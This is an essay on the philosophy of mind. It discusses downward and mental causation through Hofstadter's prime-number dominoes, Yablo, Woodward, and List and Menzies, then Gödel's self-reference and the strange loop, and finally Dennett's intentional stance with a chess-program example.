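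Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its parts may screen it off. The target's redness screens off its being scarlet, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Pain likewise screens off a precise brain state if the person would still have winced had the same pain occurred with a slightly different brain state.

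In the domino network, the input number's primality screens off its being exactly 641, because the divisor stretch would also have stayed up for 643. Being odd is less specific than being prime, but it does not screen off being prime, because the stretch would have fallen for an odd number such as 639, which is divisible by 3.

Primality also groups arrangements that would otherwise look unrelated. Yablo cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. The bodily states that would count as this desire are so varied that even someone who knew everything about cats could not give a manageable anatomical description of them. Someone with no concept of a prime number would have similar trouble describing what 2, 3, 5, 641 and 643 dominoes have in common.

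The neighbouring domino also screens off primality, which raises a further difficulty. If a jam had kept the neighbour up while the network tested 642, the next domino would also have stayed up. Yablo's condition avoids this difficulty because it compares a cause only with its parts and the wholes it belongs to. He argues that if a cause had to pass a comparison with every rival, hardly anything would be a cause. On his rough assumption that each comparison is like a coin toss, 56 per cent of the time neither of two rival candidates would count as a cause, and 98 per cent of the time none of five would.

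Critics have mainly attacked the comparison with colours. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* describes Yablo's 1992 proposal that a neural property is a specific way of having a mental property, as scarlet is a specific way of being red. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the relation between mind and brain fails several tests that colours pass. One test is that specific versions of the same general property must exclude each other. A surface cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but different physical bases for one mental state need not exclude each other. If that is right, the idea of proportion may survive, but Yablo needs another account of how a thought is part of a brain state.

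Yablo agrees with Kim that the brain state is enough for the movement, and that mental states would cause nothing if they were separate products of the brain. His defence of mental causation depends on mental states being less separate from the brain than that.

### Changing the number

James Woodward holds that, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y only through X. This seems to settle the question for the dominoes, since an experimenter can change the input from 641 to 642 and see the divisor stretch fall.

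But critics of the theory pointed out that, to show that one thing causes another, an experimenter normally holds other possible causes fixed. Nobody can hold the arrangement of the dominoes fixed while changing whether the number they are testing is prime. If the theory requires this, no higher-level state that supervenes on a lower level can cause anything, and the theory leads to Kim's conclusion, which it had seemed to refute.

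Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, says that intervening on a higher-level state also changes the lower-level state that realises it. This is reasonable. Researchers testing a drug hold diet fixed because diet can vary separately from the drug and might cause the patients' recovery. The arrangement of the dominoes is not a separate influence, since it is what makes the number prime.

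The reply works best when it doesn't matter how the experimenter brings about the higher-level change. Total cholesterol doesn't meet this condition. Raising it by adding LDL cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease, but adding HDL does not, so raising the total has no single effect. Primality does meet the condition, because every non-prime number except 1 brings the divisor stretch down. To find out whether an intention does, we would need evidence about what happens when different neural activity realises the same intention.

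Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, questions strict supervenience. If a brain state only made a mental state highly probable, the mental state could in principle vary while the brain state stayed fixed, and the experiment that the critics demand would be possible. But most physicalists would be unwilling to give up strict supervenience. The argument also doesn't apply to the dominoes, because their arrangement fully determines whether there is a prime number of them.

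Kim is still right about something important after Woodward's reply. Nobody can change an intention without changing something physical, so whatever difference an intention makes, some physical state makes too. The arrangement of the dominoes is also a cause by Woodward's test, along with the primality of the number they check.

### When one level excludes the other

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies argue that a higher-level cause can sometimes exclude a lower-level one. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if G occurs in every relevantly similar situation with F and in no relevantly similar situation without F. A sufficient cause in Kim's sense has to meet only the first of these conditions.

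We can apply both conditions to the dominoes by changing the input.

| Change to the input stretch | Is the number prime? | Does the divisor stretch fall? |
|---|---|---|
| None (641 dominoes) | Yes | No |
| One domino added (642) | No | Yes |
| Two dominoes added (643) | Yes | No |
| One domino moved by a hair's breadth (641) | Yes | No |

The stretch stays up for every prime number and falls for the others, so primality makes a difference to the result. A slight shift in one domino changes the exact starting arrangement but not the result. The exact arrangement was enough for the result, but it fails the second condition, so it is not a difference-making cause. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion. It occurs when the higher-level cause is "realization-insensitive", meaning that the effect would still occur after at least some small changes in how the cause is realised.

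Hofstadter illustrates the same insensitivity with other examples. When he was eight, he fell in love with a Chopin étude on his parents' record player. If his mother had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every air molecule in the room would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music. He also says that in the careenium, one pattern of marble collisions would do as well as another for the simmballs.

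A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one, as Kim argues. Suppose we build a simpler network that only checks whether the input matches a stored row of 641 dominoes, and knocks over a final domino if it does. An input of 643 dominoes, which is also a prime number, would leave the final domino standing. So the final domino falls because the input contains exactly 641 dominoes, not because that number is prime. List and Menzies conclude that we have to decide such cases by looking at how each system behaves, and can't do it by analysing the concept of a cause.

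They also prove that causes at two levels can coexist. In the original network, whether they do depends on which alternatives count as most similar to the actual input. The two candidate causes are that the input contains a prime number of dominoes and that it contains exactly 641. If the most similar alternatives differ by a single domino, they are 640 and 642. Neither is prime, so the divisor stretch would have fallen if there had not been exactly 641 dominoes, and both states make a difference. If every number from 600 to 700 counts as equally similar, the alternatives include 15 other primes, and only primality makes a difference.

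Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that List and Menzies's theory contains an unexplained free parameter of roughly this kind, which comes from how they decide which situations are closest to the actual one. He also argues that the theory admits too many causes. The dominoes can illustrate this. Among the numbers from 600 to 700, "prime or greater than a million" meets both conditions just as "prime" does, although the part about a million is irrelevant.

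List and Menzies anticipate this objection. They argue that context determines which situations are relevant, and that scientists typically require higher-level causal relations to hold even when the physical realisation changes. This seems true of much scientific practice, but it also means that the higher level's independence comes partly from a choice about which situations to compare.

List and Menzies's main example from neuroscience concerns monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach, and a computer program used the recordings to predict the target with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The recorded signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing have the same average. They conclude that the monkey's intention,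 rather than the exact pattern of firing, caused the reach.

The recordings suggest that much of the detail doesn't matter. They are weaker evidence that the cause was an intention, because an average firing rate is also a state of the neurons, though a coarser one. Kim can call the intention a cause if it is identical to this coarser state. If the two are distinct, List and Menzies still need a reason to prefer the intention as the cause.

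In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) distinguishes his treatment from theirs. He generally holds that proportion makes a causal claim more informative but is not required for the claim to be true. On that view, "she pecked because it was scarlet" can be true but unhelpful, and neither level has to exclude the other.

### Difference-making and production

Kim would say that this is the wrong kind of causation, because he thinks the problem of mental causation is about production, in which a cause actually brings about its effect, and not merely about what would have happened otherwise. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, the philosopher he cites, explains what production is. They argue that it can't just be sufficiency, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but does not cause it.

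Some philosophers explain causation by saying that a cause passes something like energy or momentum to its effect. A falling domino passes momentum to the next one, while a number's primality passes on nothing. This theory would suit Kim, but it has trouble with the onlooker's question, because a domino that stays up receives no push from its neighbour. On this theory, then, the neighbour does not cause it to stay up either.

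Muscle contraction raises the same problem. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that a nerve signal makes a muscle contract largely by removing an obstacle. The signal releases calcium, which shifts proteins that were blocking the contraction, and the muscle's own stored energy powers the movement. If causing a movement required an unbroken transfer of energy from cause to effect, a person's neurons would not cause her arm to move. A defender of production needs a looser definition that counts neurons as causes but still excludes intentions, and no such definition is obvious.

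Kim's argument still has some merit. List and Menzies accept that the exact neural state is sufficient for the action. They show that the intention can make the difference to whether the action happens, but they don't show that it adds a force the neurons lack.

### What Hofstadter needs

Hofstadter is not always consistent about his position. He says that primality plays a causal role because the most efficient and illuminating explanation depends on it, but he insists that no extra physical force is involved. At the end of the chapter "On Downward Causality", he says that primality is what "most truly" topples the dominoes in the prime stretch, and that this is "nothing if not downward causality". He adds that for most purposes the truest way to think about a brain is that ideas and desires push its small parts around. Yet when he discusses feedback in a simpler device, he calls the language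 of desires "nothing but a more efficient rewording" of the language of mechanics.

Maden (2025), in *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, takes Hofstadter to mean that mental properties govern physical ones. Some of Hofstadter's phrases support this reading, but his argument does not depend on it. If the laws of physics alone determine how every domino moves, as he says, then primality does not make any domino move differently than those laws and the other dominoes require. He needs downward causation only in the weak sense that changing the input from a prime number to some other number would change which dominoes fall.

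Hofstadter's argument needs more than the efficiency of higher-level explanations, because a being with unlimited memory and speed would have no use for efficiency. That being would still find that the divisor stretch stays up for 641 and 643 and falls for 642, however we rearranged the dominoes without changing their number. This pattern is a fact about the network, whether or not anyone needs a shortcut. Hofstadter can rely on such facts when he says that ideas make a difference to what people do, without claiming that ideas exert a force of their own.

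Like the gas, the domino network follows a higher-level regularity but has no desires. Hofstadter thinks a self differs from both because it involves a loop in which a system comes to represent itself. He models this loop on Gödel's proof.

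## Gödel's sentence: does self-reference help explain a self that acts?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that there is no consistent formal system of a suitable kind in which every truth of arithmetic can be derived. A formal system consists of symbols, starting formulas called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulas from them. Gödel worked with the system of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), from which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to exclude self-reference. Gödel's proof uses a sentence that is, in effect, about itself, and Hofstadter thinks a self arises in a brain in a similar way.

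### Formulas as numbers

Gödel gave every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1, the symbol = has the code 2, and S, which means "the number after", has the code 3. To number a formula, we raise the first prime number to the power of the first symbol's code, the second prime to the power of the second symbol's code, and so on, and multiply the results. The formula 0=0 has the codes 1, 2 and 1, so its number is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90. The false formula S0=0, which means that 1 equals 0, has the number 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹, or 4,200. Because each number has only one factorisation into primes, we can recover a formula from its number.

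Claims about formulas then become claims about numbers. For example, a formula begins with 0 exactly when its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4, which is true of 90 and false of 4,200. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too, and checking a proof becomes a long calculation. "Formula n has a proof" becomes the claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. The system can express this claim because Russell and Whitehead designed it to express arithmetic.

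A sentence cannot contain its own number written out in full, because the numeral would be longer than the sentence. Gödel got round this with an indirect description. W. V. Quine later found a way to do the same in English, which we can adapt as follows:

"Yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when preceded by its own quotation.

A sentence can refer to itself by describing a procedure that produces that same sentence. In arithmetic, let U(x) be a formula which means "putting x in place of the variable in formula number x gives a sentence that has no proof". This formula has a number, u. Putting u in place of x gives the sentence U(u), which logicians call G. G means that putting u in place of the variable in formula number u gives a sentence that has no proof. That sentence is G itself, so G means that G has no proof.

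Suppose the system proves only truths. If it proved G, then G would be false, so G has no proof. That makes G true and its negation false, so the system can't prove the negation either. (Gödel himself managed with a weaker assumption.)

### What the meaning of the sentence tells us

A person who knew only the rules could derive formulas for a million years without learning whether G would come next. Nenu notes that the Gödel sentence for Hofstadter's system of arithmetic fills an entire page when written without abbreviations, and nobody could tell from the symbols alone that it is about itself. But someone who knows what G means can work out that it can't be derived. Hofstadter concludes that a formula's hidden meaning "may have a peculiar kind of 'downward' causal power" over whether it has a proof.

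He is right that understanding G answers a question that no search through derivations could answer, but self-reference is not needed for this. Nenu treats chess as a formal system whose only axiom is the starting position and whose theorems are the positions that legal moves can reach. Suppose a white bishop stands on g5, a dark square, while all eight white pawns are on the board and those on b2 and d2 have never moved. White's original dark-squared bishop could not have left c1, and no pawn has been promoted to a new one, so we can tell that the position is impossible without searching through any games.

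Chess has a finite number of positions, so a complete search could in principle give the same answer. A puzzle in the first chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* allows infinitely many strings. The player starts with MI and tries to make MU. The rules allow the player to add U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. Each move leaves the number of I's unchanged, doubles it or reduces it by three. Since the number starts at one, it can never become a multiple of three, which rules out zero. A search for MU could go on forever, but this simple argument about the whole system shows that MU can't be made, even though none of the strings refers to itself.

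Nenu also denies that a formula's meaning always determines whether it has a proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence which means that it has a proof is in fact provable. Hofstadter's reading would lead us to expect that its meaning guarantees a proof, but the answer depends on which arithmetical formula stands for "has a proof". With the usual formula, the sentence is provable. Nenu cites results by Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo on other formulas that also apply to exactly the provable sentences. With some of these, the system can refute Henkin's sentence or leave it undecided.

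To see how this can happen, take a formula that means "x has a proof and x is not the number h". If h is the number of a sentence with no proof, the formula still picks out exactly the provable sentences, because the second condition excludes none of them. Using Gödel's method, we can choose h to be the number of the sentence that applies this formula to h. That sentence means that it has a proof and that h is not h, so the system can easily refute it.

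These examples disprove the general claim but don't affect G. If G had a proof, the system would have proved a falsehood, whereas Henkin's sentence leads to no contradiction either way. So we can infer from G's meaning that it has no proof, but only because the system is reliable.

### How a brain might come to represent itself

Hofstadter calls Gödel's construction a strange loop, which he defines as a "level-crossing feedback loop". It crosses levels when we read statements about numbers as statements about formulas, and it forms a loop because one of those statements is then about itself.

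Hofstadter thinks a brain forms its own loop gradually. An animal's symbols stand for the things that matter to it, and since the animal is always present in its own surroundings, he expects it to form at least a crude category for itself. People can combine symbols without fixed limit, so they can also have symbols for their own mental activity. A child kicks a ball and sees it fly, or tells a joke and hears people laugh. Others call her "you" and tell her that she is clever or bad at speaking in public. Hofstadter writes of himself, "I indirectly perceive myself through the eyes of others". What the child learns changes how she acts, which brings new reactions.

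According to Stephen Cass's review in *IEEE Spectrum*, Hofstadter concludes that a mosquito probably has no self-awareness, a dog has some, and a child takes several years to develop full human consciousness. There is a little evidence that contact with others helps self-awareness develop. Gordon Gallup and colleagues reported in 1971 that chimpanzees reared in isolation, unlike those reared with companions, did not learn to recognise themselves in a mirror. But recognising one's own body is much less than thinking of oneself as the one who decides.

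Hofstadter explains that further step by what we can perceive. We see people and balls push other things around, but we don't see particles do it. We also notice that our bodies tend to do what we want, so, he writes, "the Grand Pusher in and of our bodies is our 'I'". Since we can't perceive our own neurons, the self-symbol seems to direct the body from above.

Nenu compares this loop with M. C. Escher's print *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands appear to draw each other. Escher drew both, so the loop exists only in the picture. Hofstadter likewise says that the strange tangle in a brain is among its symbols, not among the neurons that support them. Gödel's loop is different because G really does refer to itself.

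### Nenu's case against the analogy

Nenu's most damaging objection is that Hofstadter gives no method for constructing the self-symbol, as Gödel did for his sentence. A logician can take any suitable system, build its Gödel sentence step by step and prove what follows. Nobody can construct a brain's self-symbol this way, or even explain how neurons make up an ordinary symbol such as the one for dogs. Nenu finds it plausible that a brain complex enough to represent the world would also represent itself, but calls this a "philosophical credo" that current evidence can neither confirm nor refute.

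The appeal to complexity also doesn't explain why a system that can represent itself would do so. Gödel showed that G exists among the formulas one could write in the system's language, though perhaps nobody ever writes it. Similarly, a brain able to represent itself might never do so unless something else, such as other people's reactions, led it to. Hofstadter's account of childhood therefore supplies an explanation that the mathematics cannot.

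Another objection is that a formal system has infinitely many Gödel sentences, all equally good, while a brain has one privileged self. Hofstadter could partly reply that a brain also contains fainter versions of other people's selves. According to Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a theme of *I Am a Strange Loop* is that part of one person can live in another's brain. But one self still dominates, presumably because it receives constant feedback from one body, and nothing in Gödel's proof corresponds to this feedback.

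Nenu adds that formulas are exact, unlike Hofstadter's overlapping symbols. Gödel's method depends on this exactness, since adding one S to 0=0 changes its number from 90 to 4,200. If it is unclear where one symbol ends and another begins, we can't number them this way, so we can't apply Gödel's theorem to them. The neurons underneath may well follow exact rules, but Hofstadter's parallel concerns the symbols.

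Unlike a formula, a self also changes over a lifetime and eventually dies, so it is doubtful that "cause" means the same thing in both cases. The meaning of G is a reason why G can't be derived, just as the primality of 641 is a reason why certain dominoes in Hofstadter's example stay up. But Hofstadter wants to explain how a self moves things in a brain, which requires events. Nenu grants that in everyday talk we don't always separate reasons from causes, as when we say that a joke's funniness caused the laughter, but thinks this gives Gödel's proof no special relevance to the mind.

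Klaas Landsman (2007), who reviewed the book for *Physics Today*, points out that the highest level of Gödel's loop reflects on the lowest, while the highest level of the brain, as Hofstadter describes it, reflects on itself. Gödel's loop works this way because statements about numbers turn out to describe the system's own formulas and rules. A scientist thinking about neurons would be a closer match to Gödel's loop, but Landsman remarks that scientific papers about neurons neither explain consciousness nor give rise to it.

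Hofstadter anticipated some of this, warning in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that it would be "a large mistake" to expect results from mathematical logic to hold unmodified in a completely different area. But he also wrote that anyone guided by Gödel's proof "must carry the analogy through thoroughly". If the analogy fails at the points Nenu identifies, it may still suggest a hypothesis about brains, but it is not evidence for that hypothesis.

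### The marble in the envelopes

Hofstadter has described the self's power in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the anniversary preface to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he writes that "a mere pattern called 'I' can shove around inanimate particles in the brain". Horgan likewise reports in a profile that Hofstadter thinks minds both arise from matter and influence it. But in *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter describes the "I" as "a hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination".

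In that book, Hofstadter uses a story to explain what he means by an illusion. He once squeezed a box of envelopes and felt what seemed to be a marble in the middle, but he found only layers of paper and glue that together felt like one. Glenn (2011) takes Hofstadter to mean that the self likewise results from many smaller events and has no reality of its own. Congdon (2025), in *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*, gives a more moderate reading, in which the symbol for "I" is as real as any other symbol and we are mistaken only in feeling that it is what chooses and perceives.

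Landsman accepts that the self is a collective effect, like temperature, but doesn't see what anyone gains by calling such effects illusory. Physics World's reviewer finds the argument about 641 inescapable, and so is puzzled that Hofstadter "eventually disowns" it by saying that consciousness cannot "push material stuff around" because physical law is enough to determine what happens.

Hofstadter's fullest reply is in Chapter 20 of *I Am a Strange Loop*, which Numéro Cinq (2010) describes as a dialogue between Strange Loop #641, who represents Hofstadter, and Strange Loop #642, an imaginary sceptic. Nenu cites the chapter as evidence that Hofstadter is ultimately a reductionist, for whom the self's causal power is a kind of fairy tale that helps us understand people. Hofstadter has not changed his position. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God,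 Utopia and Gaza*, asked why he calls consciousness an illusion, Hofstadter referred him to the final chapters of the book.

The marble story suggests a better answer than either extreme. Hofstadter did feel something in the box, since the paper and glue pressed against his fingers. He was wrong only to think it was a single hard object. Similarly, a person's picture of herself can affect what she does without being an indivisible thing that exerts its own force. If she believes she is bad at public speaking, she may turn down an invitation to speak that she would otherwise have accepted. By the difference-making test that List and Menzies apply to causes, this belief can be a cause. The illusion is the further impression that an "I" stands apart from such beliefs and from the brain, and moves the body from outside.

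Calling the self an illusion does not by itself imply that a self must already exist to have the illusion. An autopilot with a faulty altimeter may fly an aircraft too low because it registers the wrong height, although nothing inside it holds a mistaken belief. A brain could likewise misrepresent its own workings without containing a second self that is deceived. This explains how the error could affect behaviour, but not why it feels like anything to be a person. David Chalmers, a philosopher who was once Hofstadter's doctoral student, has similarly objected that Hofstadter's analysis has more to do with introspection and free will than with subjective experience.

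### Goals without a self-symbol

Most goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a self-symbol. A rock ant colony can find a good nest from many starting points without representing itself as a colony. Hofstadter himself thinks a mosquito probably has no self-awareness, yet it can track a person across a room and try again after a draught blows it off course.

Such animals do need some information about themselves. A singing cricket, for example, must avoid deafening itself to other sounds. In 2006, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a neuron that damps the cricket's hearing in time with its own chirps. This separates the cricket's own sounds from others, but it is a single signal with a narrow use, far simpler than the self-symbol Hofstadter describes.

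Even in Hofstadter's description of his own decisions, the self-symbol plays little part. He told Horgan that he had been torn between joining a political demonstration and staying home to work on a personal project. The two desires "battled it out", the desire to go was slightly stronger, and he went. The desires explain the choice, and the sense of an "I" who decided seems to add nothing to their strength.

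But he wanted to take part himself. Some goals are about the person who has them, such as keeping a promise made last year, saving for old age or becoming less shy. To pursue these goals, people need to represent themselves as continuing over time and as having made certain commitments. An account of how a self-symbol grows could explain a good deal about how they do this. Still, Physics World's reviewer is right that most conscious thought is not about oneself. The thirsty woman can walk to the tap without thinking about who she is, although she does need to keep track of her location.

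Hofstadter's claims about chunking, the ant colony and the dominoes do not depend on his use of Gödel. He uses the self-symbol to explain why people experience themselves as the source of their actions, but many systems act towards goals without that experience. To decide whether one of these systems really has beliefs and goals, we need a test that does not depend on whether it has a concept of itself.

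## A chess program: what it takes to have beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett, who edited *The Mind's I* with Hofstadter, proposed a test for beliefs and goals that does not require a concept of self. We treat a system as a rational agent, predict that it will do what makes sense given what it knows and wants, and check whether it does. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. An engineer can in principle trace every step it takes, yet people who play against it naturally say that it wants to win.

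### Three ways to predict one move

Suppose a woman is playing Black against a computer. The computer's rook on d1 can take her undefended queen on a1. But her own pawns on f7, g7 and h7 hem in her king on g8, and she has no other pieces, so the rook can instead checkmate her by moving to d8. The computer also has a king on h2 and pawns on g2 and h3, which gives it 20 legal moves. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three stances, or strategies, that someone could use to predict the computer's move.

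When we take the physical stance, we predict what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. An engineer would need the voltage at every point in the circuits and the signals coming in from the keyboard. She could then calculate which dots will light up on the screen, and would find that they form a picture of a rook on d8. The calculation works equally well for a damaged machine, so this is the only stance from which she can predict what a melted chip will do. For a whole computer, though, the calculation is far too long to carry out.

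From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that each part does its job. Suppose the program gives every legal move a score, with 9 points for taking a queen and 1,000 for checkmate, and plays the move with the highest score. Anyone who has read the program can predict the move rook to d8 without knowing what the chips are made of.

From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational agent. We assume it wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are. Moving the rook to d8 is checkmate, so we predict it will make that move. We don't need to know anything about the chips or the program to predict this, but the prediction fails if the design is irrational. For example, if the programmer forgot to give checkmate a score, the computer will take the queen instead, which someone using the design stance would predict.

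| Stance | What we need to know | What we assume | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's exact state, its inputs and the laws of physics | Nothing about purposes | Our physical information is wrong or incomplete |
| Design | The program, or what each part is for | Every part works as designed | A part breaks |
| Intentional | What the machine wants and knows, and how to play chess | The machine works and its design is rational | A part breaks, the design has a flaw, or we misjudge the best move |

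Most positions have no single best move. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) says an observer can usually rule out all but four or five of several dozen legal moves. The best programs now play far better than any person, so an opponent often can't tell which of the remaining moves is strongest, but she can still predict with great confidence that the computer will win.

### From prediction to belief

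In 1971 Dennett called anything that we can predict in this way an intentional system, but said that this definition does not imply that such systems really have beliefs. We could speak of the computer's "information" instead of its beliefs and make the same predictions. He added that having information, in the relevant sense, takes more than storing it. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read has a great deal of information on his shelves but can't act on it.

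Dennett (1981) goes much further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To find out what it believes, we start with the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. We attribute the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then adjust for mistakes. The chess computer would count as believing that its rook is on d1, but not that it is raining outside.

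Dennett's account seems to make belief depend on our ignorance, since someone who could calculate everything from physics would not need the intentional stance. He replies by imagining Martians who can predict the behaviour of Wall Street particle by particle. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these movements have in common, they have missed something real.

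These Martians are in much the same position as the imagined being with no concept of thirst, and a sceptic can again doubt that they are missing anything. But Dennett thinks they could not lack the concept of belief altogether, because beings that observe, predict and communicate have to view themselves as agents.

### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact test. A pattern exists in some data if a description of the data, including all the exceptions to the pattern, can be shorter than a complete list of the details. The pattern exists even if nobody has found that description.

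His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars. The computer that prints the picture also switches the colour of some dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits.

Suppose it takes 40 bits to state the rule for the bars and 10 bits to say how many dots break it. We also need to say which dots those are. A plain list uses 10 bits per exception, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. A better code numbers every possible set of that many dots and sends only the number of the right set. For example, there are about 2⁴¹⁸ ways to choose 90 dots from 900, so about 418 bits are enough to identify all 90 exceptions.

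| Dots changed | Exceptions | Rule and plain list | Rule and better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 bits | 120 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 950 bits | 468 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 bits | 775 bits |
| 33% | 297 | 3,020 bits | 868 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 bits | 945 bits |

With the better code, the description is shorter than 900 bits in every case except the last, so the bars are a real pattern even when a third of the dots are wrong. Someone who knew only the plain list would have missed the pattern in most of these pictures. When half the dots are wrong, there is no longer a pattern, even though the same program printed the picture.

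The same calculation works for chess. Suppose a computer has about 30 legal moves each turn, so recording one move takes log₂30, or about 4.9 bits. Suppose also that an observer can name six sensible moves each turn, and the computer plays one of them nine times out of ten. If the moves within each group (the six and the rest) are equally likely, an efficient record of the computer's actual moves, including those outside the six, takes about 3.3 bits per move. This saves about 1,650 bits over 1,000 moves. We also have to state how to find the sensible moves, but only once, while the saving grows with every game.

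Neither record mentions the transistors. Dennett allows for this because we often want to preserve only the part of a pattern that interests us, and that part may differ from person to person. But a precise description can still be useless. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical objects but help us predict how objects move. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use.

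Dennett denies that this makes beliefs powerless. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because it leads more people in New York to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour does. Woodward counts something as a cause if we can change it to get a different result, so this is good evidence that the belief is a cause.

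### Two levels in one grid

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, shows how two levels of description can both be true of one simple system. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's state is updated according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off.

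Three cells in a horizontal row are on, and everything around them is off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one each, so they turn off. The cells just above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

Another arrangement, of five cells, is called a glider. After four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. To find out where it will be after 400 ticks, we could apply the rule to every cell, which takes 16 million steps on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Or we could divide 400 by four and conclude that the glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally. At the level of gliders, things move, collide and disappear, even though each cell stays in place and only changes its state. The prediction about the glider holds only if nothing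 gets in its way, whereas the rule for cells has no exceptions.

Streams of gliders can carry signals, and mathematicians have proved that a large enough grid can contain a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Someone who saw only the cells could calculate the program's next move by applying the rule trillions of times, but someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could often guess the move in her head.

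Conway's rule determines every cell, so the chess player exerts no extra force. The patterns are weakly emergent and exist whether or not anyone notices them. The example shows that treating the grid as a chess player is a good way to predict it. This doesn't prove that the grid is trying to win, and Dennett's critics deny that successful prediction is enough to make that true.

### Is the test too generous?

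If successful prediction is enough for something to have beliefs and goals, almost anything might qualify. Dennett considers a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Rationally, it should stay put, and it does. He replies that the beliefs and desires add nothing, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented a desire to match. The same reply applies to the gas in two connected chambers, since counting the molecules on each side already gives us the best possible prediction.

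Dennett accepts that a thermostat has something like a few very simple beliefs, for example that the room is too cold. But these are hardly about rooms or heat, since the same device with a different sensor could control the water level in a tank. Suppose we add a camera that recognises shivering people, some facts about geography and the ability to order fuel from the cheapest supplier. Each added connection reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without changes to its internal organisation, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about this room.

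According to Dennett, there is no point between a thermostat and a human being at which real belief begins. This is plausible if belief comes in degrees, like being tall. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks a thermostat has no beliefs at all, to whom Dennett mainly replies that thermostats and human beings differ enormously.

He has not always sounded like a realist, either. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes his 1987 sketch of a consensus he saw emerging that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although in practice we can't do without talking about them. In 1991 he called his position a mild realism and left it to others to find a better label.

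### Fodor: what is written inside

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) thought that beliefs had to be particular states inside a system that represent something and help cause the system's behaviour. He defended the theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, that thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences much as English words do. On this theory, to believe that whales are mammals is to have the right psychological relation to a mental sentence with that meaning.

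By this standard, the chess computer arguably has something like a belief that its rook is on d1, because it stores a record of the position and uses it to choose a move. But Dennett had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," though no sentence with that meaning appeared anywhere in the program. The remark was still useful, because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board.

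Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen out too early. It might consider moving its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if none of those moves is aggressive enough. Since few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, it would turn to the queen too soon. Or it might try to control the centre of the board so clumsily that good opponents keep forcing its queen out, in which case the tendency comes partly from the opponents. Or the program might contain an instruction to move the queen early and carry it out without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

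Cummins agrees that such descriptions are useful but thinks it is wrong to call these tendencies beliefs. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. A person who believes in bringing out the queen early can read a chess book and change her mind, while a program that merely has the habit will keep doing it even when it loses the queen.

This is a good distinction, but Dennett can use it too, because the difference shows in behaviour. If we predicted that the program would change its play after hearing a good argument against early queen moves, we would be wrong. We could therefore often tell beliefs from habits by testing predictions in enough different situations, without looking inside the system. Fodor also replied to the queen example in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he allowed that a system can follow a rule without storing it and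 insisted only that it must explicitly represent what it is thinking about.

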